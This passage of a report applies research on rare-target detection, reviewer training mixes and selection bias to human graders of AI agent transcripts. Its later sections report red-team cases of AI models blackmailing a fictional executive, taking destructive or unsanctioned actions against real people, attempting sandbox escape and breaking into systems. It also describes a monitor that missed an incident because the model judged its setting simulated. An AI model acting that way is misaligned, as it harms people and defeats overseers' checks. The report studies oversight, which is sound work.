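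According to Caruso and colleagues, feedback contributes to these misses because, when targets are rare, people mostly hear that they were right to answer "absent". Each confirmation strengthens their expectation that the next image will also contain no target. The researchers describe the same pattern in a study of people looking for cancerous cells among healthy white blood cells. When cancerous cells were rare, feedback made both novices and experts less willing to call a cell cancerous, and without feedback neither group shifted significantly. In some other tasks without feedback, people become more willing to call a case bad as bad cases get rarer.

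By contrast, feedback summaries given after a block of trials had no reliable effect in the meta-analysis. That result comes from six estimates in a single publication, so it is weak evidence that feedback has to be immediate.

Feedback cannot be essential, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found that misses tripled. But people in their study may usually have known whether they were right without being told, because they were looking for a tool among separate, clearly visible objects, and false alarms were below 1%. Fleck and Mitroff also labelled each set of trials as high, medium or low prevalence. The drivers saw ambiguous clips for an instant, so they had much less information. Feedback seems to matter mainly because people learn from it how rare targets are.

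Transcript graders rarely learn whether a verdict was right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback probably exaggerate how far rarity would shift graders' criterion. By contrast, when a user approves an agent's actions, most approvals lead to nothing visibly bad, and each of these can look like confirmation that approving was correct. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers similarly give themselves feedback by noticing that they did not need to brake. The user's feedback is less reliable, because a leaked password may have no visible effect for weeks.

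Knowing about the effect does not seem to prevent it. In another experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, drivers missed 37% of hazards when the hazard rate was 10% and 57% when it was 1%. Half of the drivers had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but the warning made no significant difference. The 1% session contained only five hazards, so each driver's own miss rate is very imprecise.

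### Slips that people can correct

Fleck and Mitroff argued that in many of these misses, people do see the target. After answering "absent" dozens of times in a row, they may press the "absent" key out of habit and realise a moment later that they saw a tool.

They tested this with 20 young adults, who each judged 1,400 arrays of 3 to 18 objects. Half of the participants could press a key during the next trial to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 31% at 2%. Those with the key missed a similar 8% and 27% before their corrections. After their corrections, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

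Two other results suggest that people noticed their mistakes. About 94% of the corrections changed a miss into a hit. People without a correction key slowed down by about 0.16 seconds just after missing a rare target, even though nobody had told them they had missed it.

These slips would be easy to mistake for a change of criterion, because a habit of pressing "absent" also adds misses and removes false alarms. The average error rates without the correction key give a d′ of about 3.7 at both prevalences and a criterion that rises from 0.6 to 1.4. Either the habit or a demand for more evidence would produce these numbers.

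The experiment does not show that correction eliminates the effect in general. Just ten people had the correction key, each saw only 20 tools in the low-prevalence block, and their miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. Kosovicheva and colleagues later let drivers change their answer after every clip, but the drivers still missed 34% of hazards at 4% prevalence, compared with 18% at 50%. The results probably differ because of the material. People who have clearly seen a hammer can tell when they pressed the wrong key, but a driver who decided that a blurred shape was not a pedestrian has no reason to change the answer.

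Hasty responses therefore explain a good part of the effect in fast, easy tasks. Among people who oversee AI, users who approve each of a long series of agent actions with a single keypress seem most likely to respond hastily. If a command that deletes files runs immediately, the user may notice the problem only after the files are gone. A grader who spends twenty minutes on a transcript is less likely to enter a verdict by reflex, but can still stop reading early or explain away a suspicious command.

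### Professionals

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would apply to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in an urban hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, slowly enough to leave the prevalence of cancer almost unchanged. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer.

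In the normal workload, the radiologists missed about 30% of the inserted cancers. Wolfe writes that this was more than double the miss rate in the separate session, and that false alarms were somewhat less common. Because other research suggests that screening misses 20–30% of cancers, Wolfe estimates that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of those misses.

That estimate attributes the entire difference to prevalence, but a test session differs from a clinic in other ways. Calling a test image abnormal does not send a woman back to hospital, so radiologists have less reason to avoid false alarms. They may also concentrate harder when they know researchers will score their answers. Both differences would reduce misses in the test session, and the first would also increase false alarms, as higher prevalence would. Even so, the study is the strongest evidence that experts working at their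 normal pace miss more when targets are rare.

Wolfe reports similar effects among cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and among newly trained airport screeners. Hopkin describes the airport experiment in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners checked five sets of bags. Banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth, where the screeners became better at finding them. Godwin (2009) found the effect among working airport screeners too.

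Some laboratory studies of radiologists found no such effect. In 2003, Gur and colleagues reported that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease, a result Fleck and Mitroff cite to support their doubts. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues divided 22 experienced radiologists into three groups. They gave every group the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of which were abnormal, but told the groups to expect different numbers of abnormal ones. *Radiology*, a Health Imaging article on research into the same question, quotes the researchers' conclusion that there was no evidence that expectations affected experts' interpretative skills.

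These results conflict with the low-prevalence effect less than they seem to. Reed and colleagues used an ROC analysis, which measures discrimination by combining hit and false-alarm rates across a range of criteria. If rarity makes radiologists more reluctant to report disease but no worse at telling diseased lungs from healthy ones, they will miss more disease without any change in that measure. Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable change in discrimination.

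Reed and colleagues varied how many abnormal X-rays the radiologists expected, but half of the X-rays were always abnormal. The radiologists also read only thirty images, after years of seeing mostly healthy patients. Telling experts about prevalence may shift their criterion less than a long run of normal cases does.

Health Imaging mentions a useful conclusion from the null results. If prevalence barely affects how well experts interpret images, researchers can study that skill efficiently with a test set full of abnormal images. By the same reasoning, a company could use a set in which half the transcripts are bad to estimate how well its reviewers tell bad AI transcripts from good ones. But the test would probably overstate their hit rate in ordinary use, where they are likely to need more evidence before flagging a transcript.

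### Rare kinds of target

Some kinds of target can be extremely rare even when targets as a group are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied this with data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of luggage. The game let them study targets too rare to be practical in a laboratory, where one that appears once in 1,000 images might never come up in a session.

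The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives the main results from about 200 million trials. Of the 78 kinds of banned item, 30 each appeared in less than 0.15% of trials. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of trials. Mitroff and Biggs report that the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each tenfold fall in frequency lowered it by about the same number of percentage points.

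The players were not professional screeners, and they had only a phone game at stake. They had also had little practice at recognising very rare items, so some of the misses may come from not knowing what the item looks like in an X-ray, which the two-threshold account does not cover. The cause hardly matters for predicting misses, because in real screening too, people have usually had the least practice with the rarest threats.

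In mammography, some warning signs are also much rarer than cancer itself. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but Mitroff and Biggs note that one sign, architectural distortion of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05%. A radiologist who sees a cancer every few hundred cases may read thousands without seeing that sign.

AI misbehaviour probably has this structure too. Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts are bad. In 180 of them, the agent takes the same sort of shortcut, such as editing a test so that its code passes. The other 20 each contain a different kind of misbehaviour, such as copying a password or switching off a log. If reviewers detected these at the rates in the game, they would catch about 166 of the shortcuts and 5 of the others. Their overall hit rate would be about 86%, even though they would have missed three-quarters of the unusual cases. Those cases might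 include the most harmful ones.

The game's rates are only an illustration, and reviewers of AI might do better. A player has to recognise the shape of each item, whereas many kinds of AI misbehaviour share warning signs, such as an agent hiding what it has done. A reviewer who looks for any concealment could therefore catch a new kind of misbehaviour. But the drivers were also looking for a broad category, anything that would require a response on the road, and they still missed more hazards when hazards were rare.

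People also search less efficiently when they look for several things at once. Donnelly and colleagues describe experiments in which people searching for two differently coloured targets wasted glances on objects that matched neither colour. Finding one target can also lead people to miss a second one in the same image, which radiologists call "satisfaction of search". Wolfe explains that the first find sometimes uses up attention or draws it towards similar things, so despite the name, people may miss the second target even when they keep looking. A grader who has just found an edited test may therefore be more likely to overlook a copied password further down.

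Experts can also miss something conspicuous if it is unlike what they are looking for. Wolfe and two colleagues placed a picture of a gorilla in a chest scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. Only four reported the large black gorilla.

Reviewers will not become familiar with the rarest kinds of AI misbehaviour through ordinary experience. If one kind occurs in one transcript in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 to come across five examples, and would probably miss some of them.

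## What does training on mostly bad cases do to later judgement?

Reviewers who rarely see a serious failure in ordinary work can practise on red-team cases, where failures are common. Similarly, in radiology, Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016) note in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* that abnormal X-rays usually dominate teaching files. Breast radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* said that cancer-enriched sets show trainees what cancer looks like, but that the job is to find it among a wide range of normal breasts. One radiologist said that academic training does not normally cover reading normal cases.

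The closest tests of how training on mostly bad cases affects later judgement involved medical students, email users and people who label medical images for AI.

### Teaching sets of X-rays

In *Chest X-ray evaluation training* (van Geel, Kok and colleagues, 2019), 103 third-year medical students with no formal training in reading chest X-rays practised on 20 each. For 50 of the students, 14 of the 20 X-rays were abnormal, and for the other 53, six were. Students learned the right answer after each X-ray. They then judged 20 new ones without feedback, eight of them abnormal. Nobody told them what mix to expect in either set.

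| Abnormal share in practice | Abnormal X-rays caught in the test | Normal X-rays called abnormal in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | 44% |
| 30% | 89% | 30% |

Students who practised on mostly abnormal X-rays caught more of the abnormal ones in the test, but also raised many more false alarms. The group averages imply a criterion of about −0.9 for these students and −0.4 for the others, so both groups leaned towards "abnormal", the first more strongly. Discrimination (d′) was about 2.0 and 1.8 respectively. That gap is too small to mean much, because each student judged only eight abnormal X-rays and most caught nearly all of them.

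Two other measurements suggest that practice on abnormal cases shifted only the students' criterion, making them readier to call an X-ray abnormal. The two groups named the correct disease about equally often (53% and 51% of the time), and both spent about 32 seconds on each test X-ray.

If the error rates stayed the same on a ward where 10% of X-rays are abnormal, the first group would catch about 8 more abnormal X-rays and raise about 120 more false alarms for every 1,000 X-rays read. That is worthwhile only if missing an abnormal X-ray is at least 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

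The experiment repeated an earlier one by Pusic and colleagues (2012), which found the same trade-off among emergency residents (doctors in training). Those residents had some experience reading X-rays and may have known that most are normal, yet the practice mix still affected them. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Teaching Medical Image Interpretation*, Kok, van Geel and colleagues (2017) suggest this is because a doctor's mental picture of a disease includes how common it is as well as its signs. A teaching set that shows the signs accurately can therefore still mislead doctors about how common the disease is.

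Teachers disagree about what share of training X-rays should be abnormal. *Pilot Evaluation of an Online Resource for Learning Paediatric Chest Radiograph Interpretation* cites research that puts the best share at 50–70%, though its own set was about 75% abnormal. Van Geel and colleagues instead recommend large image banks with the same mix of normal and abnormal images that doctors see in everyday practice. The two recommendations serve different purposes, since students need many abnormal X-rays to learn the signs of disease and many normal ones to learn when to stop suspecting it.

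Showing trainees bad and ordinary cases side by side may also help. A 2024 review, *What works in radiology education for medical students*, describes an online course after which students recognised normal images less reliably than abnormal ones, and reports that showing the two kinds together could reduce the problem. Trainee transcript graders could similarly compare a transcript in which an agent deletes a log file to hide something with one in which it deletes a log file because the user asked it to.

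### Training against phishing

Phishing emails are a closer parallel to AI transcripts, because readers have to judge whether somebody is deceiving them. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on different shares of phishing emails and then tested them. *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, by Cranford, Singh and colleagues, describes the design. Each of 298 people first judged ten emails, two of them phishing. They then judged 40 more and learned after each whether they had been right. Depending on the group, 10, 20 or 30 of these were phishing. The final test again had two phishing emails out of ten, and gave no feedback.

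People who had seen more phishing in training caught more of it in the final test, but also flagged more legitimate emails. Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024), in *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, repeated the experiment with 297 new people and analysed both groups together. After training with 25% phishing, people needed slightly more evidence than before to call an email phishing. They needed less after training with 50%, and less still after 75%. The training mix had no reliable effect on how well people told phishing from legitimate emails.

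That null result is fairly imprecise. Each test contained only two phishing emails, so a person's hit rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Scores also varied so much that the study could easily have missed a difference of a few tenths in d′ between the training groups. The shift in criterion was much clearer (p < 0.001).

In the first experiment, people earned nothing for a wrong answer, and in the second they lost a point. The penalty made no significant difference. The formula for the best threshold gives no reason to expect a change in criterion, because the penalty applied equally to misses and false alarms, leaving them equally bad. A penalty for misses alone would have tested whether people change their criterion when misses are worse than false alarms.

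People who had trained on 50% or 75% phishing were also more overconfident afterwards, while those who had trained on 25% were less so. A reviewer who comes from a red-team project might therefore flag too many ordinary transcripts and be surer of those verdicts than before, so their confidence would be a poor guide to whether the training had worked.

Better feedback did improve discrimination. In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), people who received detailed feedback became better at telling phishing from legitimate email than people who were told only whether they had been right. The share of phishing in training again affected how readily they called an email phishing. If this holds for AI transcripts, a training course could use explanations to make reviewers better at recognising misbehaviour, but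 it would have to separately set how readily they flag it.

### A field experiment with labellers

Students and paid volunteers in a short experiment may not behave like people who label data for months. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 people on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed a blast (in this task, a cancerous cell).

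A third of the images were "gold-standard" images with known answers, and participants got feedback on those. The other two-thirds came without feedback, as unlabelled images do in ordinary labelling, and 20% of them showed blasts. The platform shuffled the two kinds together. The researchers varied only the share of blasts among the gold-standard images, which was 20% for some participants and 50% for others. Going from 20% to 50% raised the share of blasts across all the images from 20% to only 30%.

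With 20% blasts in the feedback, individual participants missed 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the normal cells. With 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The researchers did not calculate d′, but this change is consistent with people relaxing their criterion.

Participants may have leaned this way partly on purpose. Only the gold-standard images counted towards the prizes, which ran from $30 for first place to $1 for twelfth. They could not tell which images counted, so the best way to win was to judge every image as if it came from the gold-standard mix. A company that scores its transcript graders on planted cases gives them the same incentive. If half the planted cases are bad, a grader who wants a good score should treat every transcript as though it had an even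 chance of being bad.

About half of the participants gave a probability that the cell was a blast instead of answering yes or no, which made little difference to individual error rates. But when blasts were rare in the feedback, averaging nine people's probabilities missed far fewer blasts than counting nine yes-or-no votes. A person who puts the chance at 45% and one who puts it at 2% both vote "no", so a count of votes doesn't include the difference between them.

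### When more reviewers do not help

Companies often collect several labels for each case, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. Epping and colleagues tested this on older data from 96 students who had classified the same kinds of cell. The share of blasts in each block of images varied from 10% to 90%, and the students knew the share beforehand. In most conditions, a majority vote of seven students made fewer errors than the average student.

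When only 10% of the cells were blasts, however, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote missed even more. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each voter independently misses a bad case with probability m, the majority of three voters misses it with probability

m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

A majority vote misses fewer bad cases than a single voter when each voter's miss rate, m, is below one half, and more when m is above it. With seven voters who each miss 30% of bad cases, the majority misses 13%. If they each miss 60%, the majority misses 71%.

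False alarms followed the same pattern when 90% of the cells were blasts. The average student called more than half of the normal cells blasts, and adding voters raised the false-alarm rate further. This condition most resembles a red-team set. Reviewers who have all come to expect misbehaviour may agree that an innocent but odd-looking transcript is bad, so a company that takes their majority vote could wrongly flag more of these transcripts than if it had asked only one of them.

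The formula also assumes that reviewers make their errors independently, but some cases are hard for everybody. If every reviewer misses the same 30% of bad transcripts, a majority vote of seven will also miss 30%, instead of the 13% the formula predicts. Reviewers trained on the same red-team cases are likely to miss the same kinds of failure as well as lean the same way, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

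### Correcting the leaning afterwards

Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities after people had given them. Their method treats a person's stated probability as a distorted version of the true one, and assumes that the distortion is a straight line once both are written as log-odds:

ln(r′ / (1 − r′)) = slope × ln(r / (1 − r)) + shift

Here r is the stated probability and r′ is the corrected one. The shift moves every judgement towards "bad" or towards "good", and the slope makes judgements more or less extreme. The correction uses the shift and slope that make the known answers for the gold-standard images most likely.

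Suppose a labeller gives each of a set of images a 30% chance of being a blast, and half of them turn out to be blasts. With a slope of 1, a shift of 0.85 corrects this by turning 30% into 50%. The same shift turns 20% into 37% and 60% into 78%.

The researchers applied the correction first to each participant and then to the average of nine corrected participants. These results are for feedback with 20% blasts.

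| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individuals, corrected | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine yes-or-no votes | 28% | below 3% |
| Average of nine corrected individuals | about 55% | below 3% |
| The same average, corrected again | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting the individuals made them miss many more blasts. Epping and colleagues suggest that the method can be unstable when each person has judged few gold-standard images, and can overcorrect when bad cases are rare. Someone who completed the minimum of 200 images would have had feedback on only about 13 blasts.

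But the formula for the best threshold predicts most of the increase in misses. The uncorrected error rates imply a d′ of about 1.5. If 20% of cells are blasts and misses are no worse than false alarms, the best threshold for someone with that d′ misses about 58% of blasts and gives false alarms on about 5% of normal cells. The corrected error rates almost exactly match these, and total errors fell from roughly 17% of images to 14%. Misses rose because a cell counts as a blast only when its corrected probability exceeds 50%, and few cells reach that when four in five are normal. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the right cut-off is 20%, and a company can lower the cut-off without changing the probabilities.

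The average of nine people's probabilities needed a second correction because it was too cautious. Of the images with an average between about 29% and 43%, roughly three-quarters were blasts. When nine people each have some independent reason to suspect that a cell is a blast, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, but averaging their probabilities ignores this. The second correction moved many of these images above 50%, and misses fell from about 55% to 9% with little change in false alarms. It also restored the benefit of extra reviewers, so misses fell as more people judged each image instead of staying near 55%.

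The corrected crowd's error rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.2, roughly twice an individual's. If nine equally able people made fully independent errors, their combined d′ should be about 4.4, three times an individual's. The comparison is rough, but shared errors would produce this kind of shortfall.

Image classifiers trained on the labels picked up their faults, although not completely. Those trained on the yes-or-no votes missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% for the votes themselves. Among classifiers trained on labels from the group whose feedback rarely included blasts, those trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest.

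If this method is applied to AI transcripts, the corrected probabilities will depend on the share of known cases that are bad. A correction fitted on a red-team set where half the transcripts are bad produces probabilities that are right for that set. In ordinary use, where 1% of transcripts are bad, the odds would be 99 times too high, so a corrected probability of 50% would really mean 1%. Dividing the odds by 99 fixes this if bad transcripts look the same in both settings, which is doubtful when a red team has provoked the bad behaviour in ways ordinary users never would.

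### Police investigators

Police investigators spend years with people they have reason to suspect. In *"He's Guilty!"*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) reanalysed earlier lie-detection experiments using signal detection theory, then compared how police investigators and students judged videotaped suspects. Investigators were no better than students at telling lies from truth, but they called more of the suspects deceptive. Meissner and Kassin named this tendency investigator bias and found that it was stronger among investigators with more experience and training.

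If most of the people an investigator interviews are guilty, being quick to suspect them may work well on the job but lead to errors in a laboratory where many of the suspects are innocent. But nobody measured what share of these investigators' own suspects had been lying, so the study cannot show that the mix of cases caused the bias. Interrogation courses may also contribute by teaching suspicion directly.

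A more basic objection is that suspicious people may be more likely to join the police. The link between experience and bias does not show that the work makes officers suspicious, because trusting officers might leave sooner or move to other duties. The X-ray and phishing experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a training mix, and they show that the mix alone can shift a person's criterion. This makes it more plausible that police work does the same, but does not show how much of the investigators' bias comes from it.

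Red-teamers choose their work too, and someone who enjoys breaking AI systems may have distrusted them from the start. So if red-teamers flagged more ordinary transcripts than other reviewers, that would be weak evidence that the work had changed their judgement. A company could learn more by randomly assigning new graders to start on red-team or ordinary transcripts, then giving everyone the same ordinary set.

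### How long a trained leaning lasts

Most of the experiments ended too early to show whether the effect of training lasts. Van Geel and colleagues tested their students after a five-minute break, and the 2024 phishing experiment took about half an hour. Epping and colleagues gave feedback throughout. A leaning can evidently form within 20 to 40 cases and persist through the next 10 or 20 without feedback, but these studies don't show whether it would last a week.

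Workplace phishing training has a longer record, but it isn't very informative. According to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, a report on a large study, employees trained within the past 30 days did no better than those more than a year overdue for training. The benefit may have faded within a month, or training may never have helped much. Counting how many employees fall for phishing measures only misses, so it cannot show whether training made people too suspicious of legitimate email.

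Experienced professionals seem to respond to a new mix. In the hospital mammogram study, radiologists missed less than half as many cancers once half the images showed cancer, despite years of seeing mostly healthy women. In *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes* (Hardy, Flintham and Lewis, 2016), 18 radiographers caught 87.1% of abnormal X-rays in test sets with extra abnormal cases, and 78.5% in sets that matched a real workload. But they cleared normal X-rays about equally well in both, so a change of criterion probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The abnormal X-rays in the realistic sets may have been harder to detect.

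Both studies compare ordinary work with an enriched set. People may take longer to readjust to ordinary cases after a red-team set than they took to adjust to the red-team set. They soon learn that failures are common in a red-team set because they meet obvious ones. After leaving it, they have to learn from ordinary transcripts that failures are rare, and most of those transcripts give no clear sign that they were judged correctly.

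The computer model of phishing judgements by Cranford and colleagues suggests how a leaning could persist. It classifies each email by its resemblance to remembered ones, and the strength of a memory depends partly on its age through the term

ln(Σ t⁻ᵈ)

where t is the time since each encounter and d is the rate of forgetting. At the usual setting of d = 0.5, recent emails had too much influence and the model called too many emails legitimate. The researchers set d to zero, which removes the effect of age, and together with some other changes this brought the model close to human performance. Old cases then never fade, and new ones can only outnumber them. The researchers fitted the model to a single session, though, so its lack of forgetting is an assumption when it comes to weeks or months.

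In this model, the lasting effect of training depends heavily on later feedback. The model stores each training email with the correct answer, but when it later gets no feedback, it stores its own verdict as if that were correct. Suppose a reviewer learns this way, trains on 40 transcripts of which 30 are bad, and then reads 1,000 ordinary ones of which 10 are bad. If the reviewer is told the correct answers, bad cases would fall to about 4% of those in memory. If the reviewer gets no feedback and keeps flagging 30% of the ordinary transcripts, the figure would be about 32%, because each false alarm would be stored as another case of misbehaviour.

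## Do red-team results inflate beliefs about how often AI misbehaves?

Practising on mostly bad cases makes people more likely to call the next case bad, and it might also change how often they think AI systems misbehave in general. The wider the gap between the rates of misbehaviour in red-team tests and in ordinary use, the more wrong they could be. Published figures for the two rates are very far apart, though they seldom measure the same thing.

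### Rates under attack and in ordinary use

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of *agentic misalignment*, in which an AI agent knowingly harms the organisation it works for to pursue its own goal. In the best-known scenario, a fictional company plans to replace its AI email assistant, and the assistant discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and knew of no deployed model that had behaved this way.

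AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity exercise that the British government institute ran 122 times in 2026, using seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access, so they could reach real people, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, such as trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models did not do it in any of their 44 runs.

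These rates are imprecise. Nine runs out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35% even if the runs were independent. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and used. AISI also says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes OpenAI's comment that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

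Figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from both a contrived test and routine monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises part of the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing. In a coding test where testers wrote the start of the model's response, the model took destructive actions 18–25% of the time. Anthropic's automated monitoring, which checks output after the fact, found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of individual responses and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%.

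Break-ins to outside systems are rare even in security tests. Anthropic's first search found three incidents involving six of 141,006 evaluation runs, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

| Behaviour | Setting | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 | Fictional scenario with no ethical way to reach the goal | 96 of 100 runs |
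| Severely harmful action by Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated replay of a real incident | About 80% of runs |
| Destructive action by Claude Mythos Preview | Contrived coding test | 18–25% |
| Unsanctioned action by any of seven models | Security test with internet access and filters off | 10 of 122 runs |
| Attempted escape from a sandbox (a closed test environment) by Claude Opus 5.5 | Tasks that were impossible without escaping | 1.5% of runs |
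| Getting around restrictions by Claude Mythos Preview | Automated monitoring | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic's security evaluations | 6 of 141,006 runs |
| Alerts of moderate severity | OpenAI's internal coding agents | About 1,000 conversations in tens of millions of sessions |

The highest rate in the table is more than 20,000 times the rate of break-ins. But blackmailing a fictional executive and breaking into a real company are different acts, so that ratio is a poor estimate of how much red-teaming raises the rate of any one behaviour.

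The rates also use different units. An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one session. If it got around a restriction in 0.01% of completions, and these were spread evenly across sessions, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would include at least one such act. Claude Mythos Preview's rates of 18–25% and 0.01% differ by a factor of at least 1,800, but the gap could be closer to tenfold if both were measured per session.

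Changing the denominator can change a rate even more. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. After Anthropic found a fourth incident and widened its search to 481 million transcripts, the total was seven runs, or one in 69 million. That rate is about 2,900 times lower, although Claude had behaved no better. Most of the extra transcripts came from work in which Claude had no chance to break into anything. Only 9.2 million showed signs of internet access, and counting only those gives a rate of one in 1.3 million.

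Monitoring also misses some misbehaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the most serious of the four incidents. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. A very low rate of misbehaviour found by monitoring is therefore best read as a minimum.

Many of the published figures are counts, and readers can't convert them to rates without knowing the number of sessions. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported six cases and a new process for staff to report problems internally. A month later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported another four. OpenAI rated two of these critical and had taken months to discover or disclose those two. Counts like these can rise because agents misbehave more, because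 companies run more agents, or because staff have a better way to report what they see. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) similarly describes examples in four categories, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and calls their real-world impact minimal.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) gives the largest count. Its unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including failed attempts to get around guardrails, and that some came from tests resembling red-teaming. The sources gave no exact number of runs, saying only that companies conduct "hundreds of thousands" or more. A reader who remembers only "tens of thousands" therefore can't tell how often incidents occur. If there were 20,000 incidents,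 the rate would be 5% with 400,000 runs and 0.05% with 40 million.

None of the rates above comes from a random sample of customers' sessions. Anthropic thinks behaviour like that in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack, but it also says that building tests that represent deployment is an open research problem. Severe misbehaviour is almost certainly much more common in adversarial tests than in ordinary use, but we can't tell from these rates whether it is ten times or ten thousand times more common.

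### Do people allow for selection?

The gap would do little harm if people discounted the red-team results they saw. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), the psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett tested whether people discount a case they know is unusual. Participants watched a videotaped interview with a man they believed to be a prison guard. He was humane in one version and contemptuous of the prisoners in the other. The researchers told some participants that he was typical of guards, told others that he was atypical, and told the rest nothing about how typical he was.

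Participants who had seen the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than those who had seen the other guard, even when they had been told that the guard they saw was atypical. In a companion experiment, participants read a magazine article about a woman who had been on welfare for many years, along with figures that made this length of time look either normal or unusual. The article made people more critical of welfare recipients in general, whichever figures they read.

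A warning that a transcript came from a red team may therefore have less effect than its author hopes. But the experiments measured attitudes rather than estimates of frequency, and someone can think worse of guards in general without believing that any particular share of them is cruel. The participants also probably knew little about prison guards, so they had little to weigh against one vivid interview. A grader who has read hundreds of ordinary transcripts has more to weigh against one alarming case.

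In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated an average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. After that, they saw only numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. They knew how the numbers were selected, so they could have allowed for the ones they did not see.

Suppose six numbers are each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. A participant who guesses "above 100" sees 110, 130 and 150, which average 130. The three unseen numbers must be below 100, so they should average about 70, and the best estimate for all six is 100. A substantial share of participants instead used the average of the numbers they could see. Further treatments suggested that many of them had never thought about the missing numbers. The error was less common when the calculation was simpler.

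Readers of red-team results have a harder version of this task. Participants could work out how many numbers were missing and roughly what they were. Someone who reads a dozen published transcripts of an agent misbehaving seldom knows whether the testers made 50 attempts or 50,000. If people overlook missing evidence even when they have the information needed to correct for it, they are unlikely to do better without that information. But red-teamers know how many of their own attempts failed, so they may be less prone to this error than people who only read their reports.

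In *A sampling approach to biases in conditional probability judgments* (2000), Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer by drawing their own sample of cards from an index file of patients. Some participants used a file sorted by whether the woman had cancer. They drew far more cancer cards than the disease's rarity warranted, then made their estimates largely as if the sample were representative, so the estimates were much too high. Participants whose cards were sorted by test result were far more accurate.

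The usual textbook figures for this problem show how large the error can be. If 1% of women have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without, about 8% of women who test positive have cancer. In a sample with equal numbers of women with and without cancer, the figure is 89%. Participants did not correct for the imbalance, even though they had created it themselves, card by card.

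Suppose a team collects 50 transcripts of misbehaviour and 50 clean ones, then counts how many in each group show an agent deleting a log file. Because the team chose the transcripts by outcome, the comparison shows whether deleting logs is a warning sign, but not how often an agent that deletes a log is misbehaving. To find that out, the team could take a random sample of ordinary transcripts in which an agent deleted a log and count how many involved misbehaviour.

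In all three lines of research, people often failed to allow for how a sample was selected, even when they had the relevant facts. Pooling red-team and ordinary cases is the same mistake, and in the earlier example it made the estimated rate for ordinary use 31 times too high. However, none of the participants were judging AI or had months of practice.

### What ordinary experience leaves out

A user who has approved an agent's actions for months without trouble has the opposite kind of sample. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by trying it. Fifty participants read descriptions of six pairs of gambles. Another 50 could press two on-screen buttons as often as they liked to sample the outcomes before making one choice that counted.

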